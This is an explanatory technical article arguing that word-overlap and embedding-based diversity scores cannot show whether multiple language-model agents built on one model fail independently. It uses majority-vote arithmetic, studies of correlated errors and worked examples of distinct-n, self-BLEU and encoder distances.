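# Why word-based and embedding-based diversity scores do not show whether language-model agents fail independently

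## Agents built on one model, and what it means for their errors to be independent

A large language model is a program that writes text one word or word fragment at a time. It usually picks each one partly by chance, so the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Developers use this variation by asking a model the same question several times, often under different instructions, and keeping the most common answer. In this setup, an agent is one run of the model with its own prompt, persona, tools or sampling settings. Its conclusion is the answer it commits to, apart from the surrounding words and arguments.

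Developers hope that the agents will make different mistakes and that a vote will correct them. Checking this directly requires questions with known answers, which are often scarce. Developers commonly score how varied the agents' texts are instead, with measures such as distinct-n, self-BLEU, embedding dispersion or the Vendi Score. Whether such a score is an adequate substitute depends on what conditions the agents must meet for a vote to correct their mistakes.

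### How one model produces different answers

The simplest method, self-consistency, samples several chains of reasoning from one prompt and keeps the most common answer. Other systems give each agent a role. In *Social Chain of Thought* (Coburn, Sanner and Silver, 2026), one model invents five medical specialists suited to a patient's case and then plays all five. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) uses three GPT-5.5 Chat agents to judge whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. A sceptic looks for contradictions and gaps, an advocate accepts paraphrase and direct inference, and a domain expert checks that the evidence covers every quantity and name. The agents have different instructions but share the same model and evidence.

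Temperature, the most common sampling setting, controls how random the model's choices are. The model gives each candidate for the next fragment a score z, and the candidate's probability is proportional to exp(z/τ), where τ is the temperature. If the choice is between two candidates one point apart, the model picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) shows endings that a small model of that period wrote for a story about a fire next door. At a temperature of 0.25, four of the five endings are the same four-word sentence. At 1.1, all five differ, and one is ungrammatical.

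Personas also clearly affect how agents write. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a classifier identifies which of 43 personas the author of a post or comment had 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for guessing. When all the text comes from one model, Google's open model Gemma, the classifier's accuracy is 50.8%. Some developers expect such variation to affect errors as well. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) recommends varying temperatures and system prompts to make agents' errors less correlated. But recognising an agent's persona from its writing does not show which questions the agent gets wrong.

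### What a majority vote needs

Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions by majority vote, and each agent is right 70% of the time. Their errors are independent if learning that one agent is wrong does not change the chance that another is wrong. In that case, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the vote is right 78.4% of the time. Five such agents would reach 83.7%, and accuracy would approach 100% as more were added, a result known as the Condorcet jury theorem. If the three agents always fail on the same questions, they always give the same answer, and the vote is right 70% of the time, the same as a single agent.

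Real panels lie somewhere between these two cases. For N agents with accuracy p and an average correlation ρ between their records of right and wrong answers, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes as p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ). As the panel grows, this variance shrinks towards zero if the agents are uncorrelated, but never falls below p(1 − p)ρ if the correlation is positive. *Odds Law* (2026) turns the same relation into an effective number of independent voters, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand agents give a vote share about as steady as ten independent ones would. The effective number describes how steady the vote share is, but how often the majority is right depends on more than the correlation, as agents built on one model illustrate.

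When two runs of a model answer the same question, their errors are independent given that question, because the program makes each random choice afresh. Across questions, their errors still correlate because some questions are harder for the model than others. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) prove in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* that when the chance of error varies from item to item, copies of a model all fail together more often than their average error rate would imply.

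Suppose a model is right in 95% of runs on half the questions and in 45% of runs on the other half. Its average accuracy is 70%, as before. If one run has failed, the question probably belongs to the harder half, so another run has probably failed too. The correlation between two runs is 0.30. A vote of three is right 99.3% of the time on the easier half and 42.5% on the harder half, or 70.9% overall, so nearly all of the gain expected from independent runs is lost. Adding more agents lowers overall accuracy, because each new vote on the harder half is more likely wrong than right, and a very large panel would end up at 50%. *Odds Law* proves that a majority vote still converges on the truth as agents are added, though more slowly, if shared causes never push the agents below even odds.

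That result does not follow from the correlation alone. *The Six Sigma Agent* makes the simpler assumption that the agents behave as one on a fraction ρ of questions and independently on the rest. At the same correlation of 0.30, its formula gives a three-agent vote an accuracy of 75.9%, five points higher. The paper also concludes that eleven agents with a 5% error rate can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. Its formula does not support this, because the panel's error rate at that correlation is 4.95%, almost the same as a single agent's.

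When researchers poll one model repeatedly, the majority answer is sometimes more accurate than a single answer and sometimes less. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) drew 25 answers per question from each of five open models. On BoolQ, a set of factual yes-or-no questions, GPT-OSS-20B's single answers were right 74.0% of the time and its majority answers 79.9%, but with only 100 questions, the margin of error is wider than the gain. On the commonsense test Com2Sense, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 51.7% for single answers to 28.3% for the majority.

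### Counting shared failures

The usual way to examine a pair of agents is a two-by-two table. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, set out this table and the statistics that follow from it, for programs that sort inputs into categories. The same counts work for language-model agents. Here are two agents on 100 questions, each right on 70:

| | Agent B right | Agent B wrong | Total |
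|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A right** | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| **Agent A wrong** | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Correctness correlation is the correlation, taken across questions, between the two records of right and wrong answers. When each record consists of ones and zeros, statisticians call it phi. To compute it, multiply the two cells where the agents match, subtract the product of the two cells where they differ, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

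phi = (60 × 20 − 10 × 10) / √(70 × 30 × 70 × 30) = 1,100 / 2,100 ≈ 0.52

Phi is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical records. It turns negative when the agents tend to fail on different questions.

A double fault is a question that both agents get wrong. The table contains 20, a rate of 0.20. Independent errors would give a rate of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and fully shared errors would give 0.30. The rate is easy to interpret because a double fault in a panel of three leaves at most one correct vote. But it also falls when the agents become more accurate, so it reflects both accuracy and dependence.

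Neither figure shows which wrong answers the agents gave, but this can decide the vote on a multiple-choice question. If two of three agents are wrong and chose the same option, that option wins two to one, but if they chose different options, the vote is a three-way tie and the right answer may win the tie-break. Agreement when both are wrong is the share of double faults on which the two agents give the same wrong answer. If they do so on 15 of 20 double faults, the agreement is 0.75, whereas picking at random among three wrong options would give 0.33.

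A panel can do better than independence if its members err on different items. Kuncheva and Whitaker consider a team of seven members, each right on 60 of 100 items. The majority vote is right on 60 items if the members are identical and on about 71 if they are independent. But the team casts 420 correct votes in all, and a majority needs only four per item, so the vote could in principle be right on all 100 if no more than three members erred on any one item. Shared errors can also help, depending on how the members are used. Beaumaster and Schrater compare two uses of a pair whose members are each wrong 20% of the time. If a task fails only when both err, sharing all errors raises the failure rate from 4% under independence to 20%. If it fails when either errs, sharing all errors lowers the rate from 36% to 20%. Majority voting is like the first case because members back one another up,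 so shared errors make it less accurate.

### How often models fail together

The broadest evidence on shared errors comes from comparing different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and one with 71. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choice. On the larger one, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models, even unrelated ones. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike.

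Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters instead of questions and required them to choose A, B, C or D for each. No option was correct, so shared knowledge could not make the models agree. The choices of some pairs of models still correlated, at up to 0.35, which the researchers attribute to tendencies that similar design and training build into different models. Without correct answers, the test could measure only correlation between answers, not between errors.

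Such overlap reduces the benefit of voting. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports on three models that decide how betting questions turned out, each right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, their vote would have been right about 91% of the time. It was right 82.93% of the time, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.529 to 0.689. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%.

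All of these studies compare different models. The agents considered here share one model, including its knowledge and its gaps, and the available measurements show even greater overlap between them. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 accept-or-reject votes from 28 models. They estimated a latent correlation, which assumes a continuous score behind each vote and is generally higher than phi on the same data. It was about 0.6 for models from different families. For repeated samples of one model at a temperature of 0.7, the median was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. Under their formula, an infinitely large committee of equal members, each with accuracy p, is right with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the latent correlation. If each agent is right 70% of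 the time, the committee would be right 75.3% of the time at a latent correlation of 0.59, and only 71.6% at 0.84.

Copies of a more accurate model can still make the same errors. Beaumaster and Schrater had models read records of the card game Hanabi and infer which of two hint conventions each player followed. When the record contained evidence of the convention, GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini were all wrong in 16% of cases. Three copies of Opus 5.5 were all wrong in 9%, compared with the 0.15% expected if their errors were independent. By this measure, the three copies of Opus 5.5 were equivalent to about 1.1 independent observers. Opus 5.5 made far fewer of the errors that vary from run to run, so most of its remaining errors were shared by all three copies.

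Different personas reduce the correlation between agents' errors less than their visible effect on the text might suggest, though the results are uneven. With the model Qwen-2.5-32B, Coburn and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.690 between agents with the same persona and temperature, 0.677 when only the temperature differed and 0.648 when only the persona did. The intervals around 0.690 and 0.648 overlap. Their full system still recovered 60.7% of the correct diagnoses, against 53.1% for a single agent. However, it produces a ranked list, which can include a diagnosis that only one specialist proposed before discussion, whereas a majority vote on a single answer would have dropped it.

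The effect of assigning roles varied widely in Ji's panel. On one set of claims drawn from Wikipedia, phi was 0.288 between the sceptic and the advocate, but 0.927 between the advocate and the domain expert. On another set, where each claim combined four claims, phi between the sceptic and the advocate reached 0.983. The panel accepted fewer than 4% of the claims in that set that the evidence supported, so the agents failed together on nearly all of them. The agents also read one another's arguments before giving a verdict, which may have made their errors more correlated. Still, the sceptic's low phi on the first set shows that prompts can sometimes separate the errors of agents built on one model.

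### Wording, argument and conclusion

A score computed from text responds to whatever varies in the text, and a response varies in more than its answer. Suppose a shop sells a jacket for $80 after a 20% discount, and four agents have to give the original price:

| Agent | Response | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The discount was 20% of $80, which is $16. Adding it back gives $96. | $96 |
| 2 | Ninety-six dollars! A fifth of eighty is sixteen, so just put that back on top. | $96 |
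| 3 | A 20% rise undoes a 20% cut, and 80 × 1.2 = 96. | $96 |
| 4 | $80 is 80% of the old price, so the old price was 80 ÷ 0.8 = $100. | $100 |

Agents 1 and 2 give the same argument in different words. Agent 3 argues differently but reaches the same wrong price, $96. Only agent 4 gets the correct price, so a vote among the four returns $96.

Form diversity is variation in wording, syntax, layout and tone, and content diversity is variation in what the responses say. Tevet and Berant draw this distinction and illustrate it with two sets of replies to someone who asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. In one set, all five replies say in different words that the speaker didn't miss much. In the other, one reply says the speaker missed everything, another says they missed nothing, and another asks why they care. Both sets vary in form, but only the second varies in content. *Evaluating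 the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) finds low agreement between form-based and content-based diversity scores.

Agents that differ in content can still reach the same conclusion. Agents 1 and 3 give different reasons but would cast the same vote. Different conclusions do not guarantee a useful panel. An agent that answered $64 would add a new conclusion but also another error. It and agent 1 would both be wrong with different answers, which is a double fault without agreement.

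Tevet and Berant also note that people can easily say one thing in many ways but can hardly say different things without changing the words. A change of conclusion therefore nearly always changes the text, though the change may be very small. If Agent 1 replaced $96 with $100 and left every other word in place, its wrong vote would become a right one.

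## Distinct-n and self-BLEU: counting shared words

Distinct-n and self-BLEU count the n-grams, or sequences of n neighbouring words, that recur in a set of responses. For example, "the ball costs" contains two bigrams (two-word sequences): "the ball" and "ball costs". Researchers designed both scores to detect repetitive text generators, and neither accounts for the meaning of the words.

### Distinct-n

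Early neural-network chatbots answered almost any message with a safe phrase. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained one on film subtitles and found that four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its replies. They developed a way to choose replies that fitted the message more closely. To show that the new replies were more varied, they counted the different single words and bigrams across all the replies and divided each count by the total number of words. For bigrams, the result rose from 0.014 to 0.066.

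Later researchers usually divide by the number of n-grams instead:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams in the set / total number of n-grams in the set

The score is 1 if no n-gram occurs twice and approaches 0 if the same few phrases keep coming back.

Li and colleagues had already noticed that penalising overlap between candidate replies made the wording more varied but not the meaning, giving the example of "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue". They were also scoring replies to thousands of different messages, where shared wording was a fault. Agents that answer the same question have good reason to share words, because they are writing about the same thing.

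### Self-BLEU

Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) introduced self-BLEU in *Texygen*, a platform for comparing text generators. Many of these generators were trained against a second network that tried to distinguish their output from real text. Such generators sometimes produce only one sentence, or a few very similar ones, a failure known as mode collapse. To detect it, Zhu and colleagues measured how closely each generated sentence resembled the rest.

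For the measurement they borrowed BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, had designed to grade a machine translation against one or more human translations, the references. BLEU has three steps:

1. For each n from 1 to N, usually 4, find the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. An n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in any single reference. Without this clipping, the candidate "the the the the the the the" would score 7/7 against "The cat is on the mat". With clipping, it scores 2/7.
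2. Take the geometric mean of these clipped precisions p₁ to p_N.
3. Multiply by a brevity penalty, BP. If c is the candidate's length and r is the length of the closest reference, BP is 1 when c > r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. The two-word candidate "of the" can have perfect precision, but against a closest reference of 16 words its penalty is e^(−7), or about 0.0009.

The result is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

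Self-BLEU computes a BLEU score for each response, using all the others as references, and averages the scores. Self-BLEU-2 counts sequences of up to two words, and self-BLEU-4 counts sequences of up to four. A lower value means less overlap, so researchers read it as more diversity. In tests on image captions, Zhu and colleagues found a self-BLEU-4 of 0.848 for the text generator LeakGAN and 0.583 for a model trained only to predict the next word.

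BLEU also rises with the number of references, because each added reference supplies more n-grams to match. Papineni and colleagues scored the same human translator at 0.257 against two references and 0.347 against four. The self-BLEU of a panel of three agents therefore cannot be compared with that of a panel of ten. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) notes that the Texygen paper, which introduced self-BLEU, does not make clear how many sentences it compared, and uses 1,000 sentences.

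### One price in three wordings, three prices in one

A well-known puzzle shows how the scores treat conclusions. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents, but many people say 10. Suppose two panels of three agents respond as follows:

| | Set P: one conclusion, three wordings | Set N: three conclusions, one wording |
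|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | the ball costs 10 cents | the ball costs 5 cents |
| **Agent 2** | ten cents is its price | the ball costs 10 cents |
| **Agent 3** | you would pay a dime | the ball costs 15 cents |

Each set has 15 words. In set P only "cents" occurs twice, so there are 14 different words and distinct-1 is 14/15, or 0.93. In set N the words "the", "ball", "costs" and "cents" appear in every sentence, so there are 7 different words and distinct-1 is 7/15, or 0.47. Each sentence has four bigrams, which makes 12 per set. All 12 are different in set P, so distinct-2 is 12/12, or 1. In set N, "the ball" and "ball costs" occur three times each, so distinct-2 is 8/12, or 0.67.

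In set N, four of the first sentence's five words occur in the other two sentences, and so do two of its four bigrams. All the sentences have the same length, so the brevity penalty is 1 and the first sentence's BLEU-2 score is √(4/5 × 2/4) ≈ 0.63. The other two sentences get the same score, so self-BLEU-2 for the set is also about 0.63. In set P, no two sentences share a bigram, so every bigram precision is 0, and so is self-BLEU-2.

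Both scores rank set P as more diverse than set N, although P's three agents all make the same error and their vote returns 10 cents. Set N contains the right answer and two different errors, so its vote is tied.

The zero for set P comes partly from the geometric mean, which is 0 whenever any one precision is 0. Papineni and colleagues expected this to be extremely rare because they intended BLEU for collections of many sentences, but it happens easily with a few short answers. Self-BLEU-4 is 0 even for set N, since every four-word sequence in that set includes the price. A common remedy is to add one to the numerator and denominator of each precision for sequences longer than one word. Self-BLEU-4 is then 0.16 for set P and 0.53 for set N, and the ranking stays the same.

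### A changed answer in a long response

The price makes up a fifth of each sentence in set N, but in a long response the answer takes up a much smaller share of the text. A response of 200 tokens (words or word fragments) has 199 bigrams. Replacing one token changes at most two of them, the one that ends with that token and the one that begins with it.

Suppose two agents write the same 200 tokens, with no bigram repeated within a response. Their distinct-2 is 199/398, or 0.500. If one agent changes its answer by replacing a single token, distinct-2 rises to 201/398, or 0.505, and self-BLEU-4 falls from 1 to no lower than 0.987. Replacing ten scattered words of the explanation with synonyms instead would change up to 20 bigrams and raise distinct-2 by up to ten times as much, without changing the agent's vote.

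When agents reach different answers, their responses usually differ in more than one token, because their calculations differ too. A response may also state its answer several times. Different answers can therefore affect the counts more than in this example, but the counts do not separate this effect from that of different phrasing.

### Length, tokenisation and boilerplate

Distinct-n falls as texts get longer because writers reuse common words. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, trace this observation to 1944 research on children's language. Every word a child says adds to the total, but only a new one adds to the number of different words. They also drew sets of 2,000 sentences at each of several lengths from a fixed distribution of words, and the score dropped sharply as the sentences grew longer.

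*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) scores news articles by the sum of distinct-1 to distinct-4, which has a maximum of 4. The full articles, which averaged 452 words, scored 2.64, while their first three sentences alone scored 3.04. An instruction to answer briefly could therefore raise a panel's distinct-n without changing any agent's conclusion. Self-BLEU, by contrast, correlated only weakly with length.

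Liu and colleagues correct for length by dividing the number of different words by the number one would expect if every word in the vocabulary were equally likely:

adjusted score = D / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

Here D is the number of different words, C is the total number of words and V is the size of the vocabulary. On everyday dialogue, two chatbots had the same distinct-1, but one wrote replies averaging 9.9 words and the other 8.7. After the adjustment, the chatbot with longer replies scored higher, 5.23 to 4.80, and human raters agreed with that ranking.

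The correction suits large collections better than small panels. With a vocabulary of 30,522, a text of 20,000 words is expected to contain about 14,700 different words, so the adjustment is substantial. Three responses of 200 words each, 600 words in total, are expected to contain 594 different words. The adjusted score is then only 1% higher than distinct-1, even though common words recur often in a text of that length.

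Other corrections adjust the vocabulary count or the texts themselves. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) uses four vocabulary measures designed for texts of different lengths, including the root type-token ratio, which divides the number of different words by the square root of the total number of words. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* cuts all texts to the length of the shortest. This makes scores comparable, but researchers must recompute every score when they add a shorter text. Truncating agents' responses can also remove their conclusions, which often come at the end. None of these adjustments reverses the ranking of sets P and N, whose sentences all have five words.

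The scores also depend on tokenisation, the rules for splitting text into units. A program that compares words treats "10" and "ten" as unrelated. If it first converted number words to digits, the first two sentences of set P would share the bigram "10 cents", and the set's self-BLEU-2 would rise from 0 to 0.21. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* suggests that counts over characters may capture some of the meaning in Chinese or Japanese, where one character can have its own meaning.

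Shared boilerplate has a larger effect. Suppose all three agents in set P begin with the same ten words, "Let us check every number here before we answer this". Their conclusions stay the same, but the scores change:

| | Set P | Set P with a shared opening | Set N |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distinct-1** | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| **Distinct-2** | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| **Self-BLEU-2** | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

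Distinct-2 and self-BLEU-2 now rank set P as less diverse than set N, while distinct-1 still ranks P as more diverse. A developer can remove a known template before scoring. To find unknown templates, *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* recommends a self-repetition score, which takes each four-word sequence in a text and counts how many other texts contain it. It also recommends the compression ratio, the size of the combined texts divided by their size after compression with a program such as gzip. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio indicates low diversity.

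### Personas and syntax instructions in a study of search queries

Some prompt instructions affect these scores much more than others. In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026) had six language models turn fixed lists of requirements, such as a make, a maximum price and a mileage limit, into search queries for a British car marketplace. Each model did this under nine kinds of prompt. One was plain, one described a person from a particular part of Britain, and the other seven used personality traits, suggested adjectives and syntax instructions, alone or in combination. The syntax instructions specified a grammatical form, such as a noun phrase, a string of keywords or a question. Because the lists were the same under every prompt, the queries were supposed to differ in form but not in the requirements they expressed.

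The four prompts with syntax instructions came out as the most diverse on both distinct-2 and self-BLEU-4. Personality traits, adjectives or both together moved distinct-2 by no more than 0.003 from the plain prompt, and the demographic descriptions raised it by 0.007. The self-BLEU-4 figures show how much the effect depended on the model:

| Model | Plain | Personality | Syntax | Personality and syntax |
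|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 0.591 | 0.610 | 0.440 | 0.376 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 0.582 | 0.547 | 0.469 | 0.436 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 0.662 | 0.658 | 0.649 | 0.656 |
| **DeepSeek-R1 (distilled)** | 0.606 | 0.580 | 0.587 | 0.582 |
| **Hunyuan-A13B** | 0.582 | 0.626 | 0.620 | 0.623 |
| **Qwen3-Next** | 0.524 | 0.641 | 0.645 | 0.647 |
| **Mean** | 0.591 | 0.610 | 0.568 | 0.553 |

Adding the syntax instruction lowered mean self-BLEU-4 by about 0.04 across the four pairs of prompts that differ only in that instruction. Adding personality traits lowered it by about 0.001 in the corresponding comparison. Gemini and Opus account for most of the syntax instruction's effect. Qwen3's queries became more repetitive under every instruction.

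The personality prompts did change the wording. In samples of 100,000 words, they increased the number of different words by 738 on average, while the syntax instructions reduced it by 29. But the personality prompts also made queries 3.4 words longer, while the syntax instructions made them 2.1 words shorter, so length may explain part of the difference in distinct-2.

Ventirozos and colleagues then trained a small program on the queries from each prompt to turn a search back into a list of requirements, and tested the programs on queries written by people. Personality traits improved accuracy by 1.7 points out of 100 on average and syntax instructions by only 0.8, even though syntax instructions had raised the diversity scores most. Some of the variety also came from errors. A committee of three models reviewed the 927 queries that every program got wrong. It judged that 42% of those written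 under all three instructions departed from the requirements, compared with 28% of those written with personality traits alone, though it was stricter than an author who rechecked 100 of them. In one query, a minimum price of £500 had become "under £500", which reverses the requirement but changes little of the text.

The study shows that an instruction about grammar can raise both scores while the requested content stays fixed. A rise in distinct-2 after a change to the prompt for a panel of agents could have the same cause. The study covers one marketplace and did not involve agents answering a question.

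### What the scores detect

Both scores are good at finding repeated text. They helped identify the chatbots' stock phrases and the collapsed generators, and Ventirozos and colleagues still recommend them for detecting a model that reuses a few templates. For a single text, one minus distinct-n measures how much the text repeats itself, and *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) lists this measure as seq-rep-n. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* cut news summaries to equal length and found, using self-BLEU, that the models' summaries overlapped with one another more than human-written summaries did.

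This makes the scores a quick first check on a panel. Self-BLEU compares every response with all the others, so its computing time grows with the square of the number of responses, but it stays short for a handful of agents. If the responses are identical word for word, their conclusions are too, and the vote gives the same answer as a single run. A developer who sees a self-BLEU of 1 could raise the temperature or change the prompts.

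A low self-BLEU or a high distinct-n is harder to interpret, because nonsense also scores well. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* took sets of four sentences that GPT-4-turbo had written about everyday situations and shuffled the words within each sentence. Shuffling raised distinct-4 from 0.930 to 0.999 and lowered self-BLEU-3 from 0.205 to 0.033. Raising the temperature until the agents' sentences begin to lose coherence could improve both scores in the same way.

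## Embedding dispersion: what distances between texts respond to

Distinct-n and self-BLEU find no overlap between "10 cents" and "a dime" because the phrases share no words. Embedding dispersion can reflect their similar meaning. It uses an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a vector, or embedding, of several hundred numbers. The encoder is trained to give related texts vectors that point in similar directions. The dispersion of a panel is the average distance between its agents' vectors. But a vector also depends on a text's topic, style and length, and the conclusion is often a small part of a response.

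### From a response to a distance

Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026), in *emb-diversity*, present a software tool that computes 22 diversity scores from embeddings. Mean pairwise distance, one of its three default scores, takes five steps:

1. A program splits each response into tokens.
2. The encoder computes a vector for each token, taking the surrounding text into account.
3. Pooling turns the token vectors into a single vector for the response. Some encoders average them. Others keep only the last one, which in a model that processes text from left to right is the only one to reflect the whole text.
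4. For each pair of responses, the program computes the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v, cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine.
5. The program averages the distances over all pairs.

For example, if the cosines among three agents are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the distances are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, and the dispersion is 0.10.

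Encoding a response can reduce its conclusion's influence on the measured distance. Most encoders accept a limited number of tokens and drop the rest, so the vector may not include an answer at the end of a long response. The tool by Su and colleagues can avoid this by encoding a long text in chunks and combining the results. If an encoder averages the token vectors of a 200-token response, the vector of the token that states the answer makes up 1/200 of the average, although that token also influences its neighbours' vectors. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) chose an encoder that keeps the last token's vector because averaging might dilute a small factual change.

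### How training mixes topic, style, length and facts

Developers usually train encoders for comparing texts by contrastive learning. Each training example has an anchor text, a positive that should lie close to it, and negatives that should lie further away. The loss, which training tries to make small, is typically

loss = −log [ exp(s(A, P)/τ) / Σ exp(s(A, D)/τ) ]

Here s is the cosine, A is the anchor and P is the positive. The sum runs over the candidates D, which are the positive and all the negatives. The constant τ is a temperature with the same mathematical role as the sampling temperature. The loss is small when the anchor's cosine with the positive is higher than its cosines with the negatives.

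Only the differences between cosines affect this loss. At the temperature of 0.05 that Adeola used, a positive whose cosine is 0.10 higher than a negative's gets about 7.4 times the negative's weight. At 0.01, the temperature used to train the encoder E5, a difference of 0.02 has the same effect. An encoder can therefore train successfully while all its cosines stay within a narrow, high range.

What an encoder learns depends on the text pairs it is trained on. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) describes style encoders trained with texts by the same author as positives and texts by different authors as negatives. General-purpose semantic encoders learn mainly from search data and from sentence pairs labelled by whether one implies the other. If the negatives are about other subjects, the encoder can identify the positive by topic alone, so it can do well in training without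 representing details such as an exact price or date.

The loss also does not reserve separate coordinates for topic, style, length and facts. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if such factors are independent and normally distributed, a model that blends them can fit the same texts as well as one that separates them. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the texts alone which coordinate, if any, represents the property they want to measure. A coordinate does sometimes mainly reflect one property. *SPARTA* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.956 between text length and a single coordinate of the encoder SONAR across 790 texts.

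Suppose, as a simplification, that every response has a vector of length 1, and that the question accounts for 0.90 of its squared length, the wording for 0.08 and the conclusion for 0.02. Two agents with the same conclusion and unrelated wording have a cosine of 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.92, while two with the same wording and unrelated conclusions have a cosine of 0.90 + 0.08 = 0.98. The agreeing pair is therefore four times as far apart in cosine distance as the disagreeing pair, 0.08 against 0.02. Real vectors do not divide so neatly, and the shares differ between encoders, so experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

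### FOF-Bench: one changed fact against a full rewrite

An encoder can move a text's vector a long way when only the wording has changed, and hardly move it when a small edit has reversed the conclusion. Adeola's benchmark, FOF-Bench, tests for both errors. It consists of 83,263 triplets built from encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts, short stories and logic exercises. For each original text, a language model wrote a faithful rewrite in a different style and a near-copy with one altered fact. One original describes calculations for charged particles moving outside a magnesium surface. The near-copy changes "magnesium" to "beryllium", while the rewrite still refers to magnesium but uses more than twice as many words. Other near-copies change a number, reverse a direction or swap cause and effect.

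Adeola tested F2LLM-v2-80M, a small encoder with 80 million parameters, on 8,327 held-out triplets, each made up of an original text, an altered near-copy and a faithful rewrite. In 99.58% of them, the encoder placed the near-copy closer to the original than it placed the rewrite. The original's mean cosine similarity was 0.992 with the near-copy and 0.827 with the rewrite, so the rewrite was about 21 times as far away in cosine distance.

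Adeola then fine-tuned the encoder on 66,610 other triplets, with the rewrites as positives and the altered copies as negatives:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Mean cosine, original and faithful rewrite** | 0.827 | 0.982 |
| **Mean cosine, original and altered copy** | 0.992 | 0.950 |
| **Triplets ranked correctly** | 0.42% | 29.37% |
| **Accuracy at classifying how two sentences relate logically** | 71.1% | 52.9% |
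| **Correlation with experts' ratings of summaries' consistency** | 0.206 | 0.020 |

The gap between the two cosines moved in the right direction in 98.5% of triplets, and the averages ended up in the right order, but the altered copy was still closer in about 71% of triplets. The averages were in the right order even though most rankings were wrong because the correct rankings tended to have larger margins.

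The last two rows of the table show problems with the fine-tuned encoder. Since the faithful rewrites kept every fact, the encoder learned to treat missing facts as differences. Experts gave one news summary top marks for consistency, but fine-tuning lowered its cosine with the full article from 0.91 to 0.45. An encoder like this could place a brief answer far from a detailed one that reaches the same conclusion. The fine-tuned encoder also remained sensitive to shared names. A summary that attached false claims to the right footballers had a cosine of 0.89 with its article, up from 0.41 before fine-tuning.

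The 99.58% comes from one small encoder, tested on texts that a language model wrote and people did not systematically check. The rewrites were also much longer, averaging 574 words against 116 for the originals and the near-copies. Length clearly contributed to the near-copy's lead, which before fine-tuning averaged 0.119 for the quarter of rewrites that had expanded least and 0.217 for the quarter that had expanded most. About one rewrite in six exceeded the encoder's limit of 1,024 tokens and lost its end. FOF-Bench has no altered copies as long as the rewrites, so it cannot show how large the gap would be from style alone. It does show that an encoder can place texts with the same facts far apart and texts with different facts very close together.

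### Negations and numbers

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) reports similar problems with negation in a wider range of encoders. It compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine encoders placed the negation closer to the original sentence than they placed the paraphrase, and the ninth placed both equally close. In one encoder, the cosine similarity to the original was 0.94 for the negation and 0.82 for the paraphrase.

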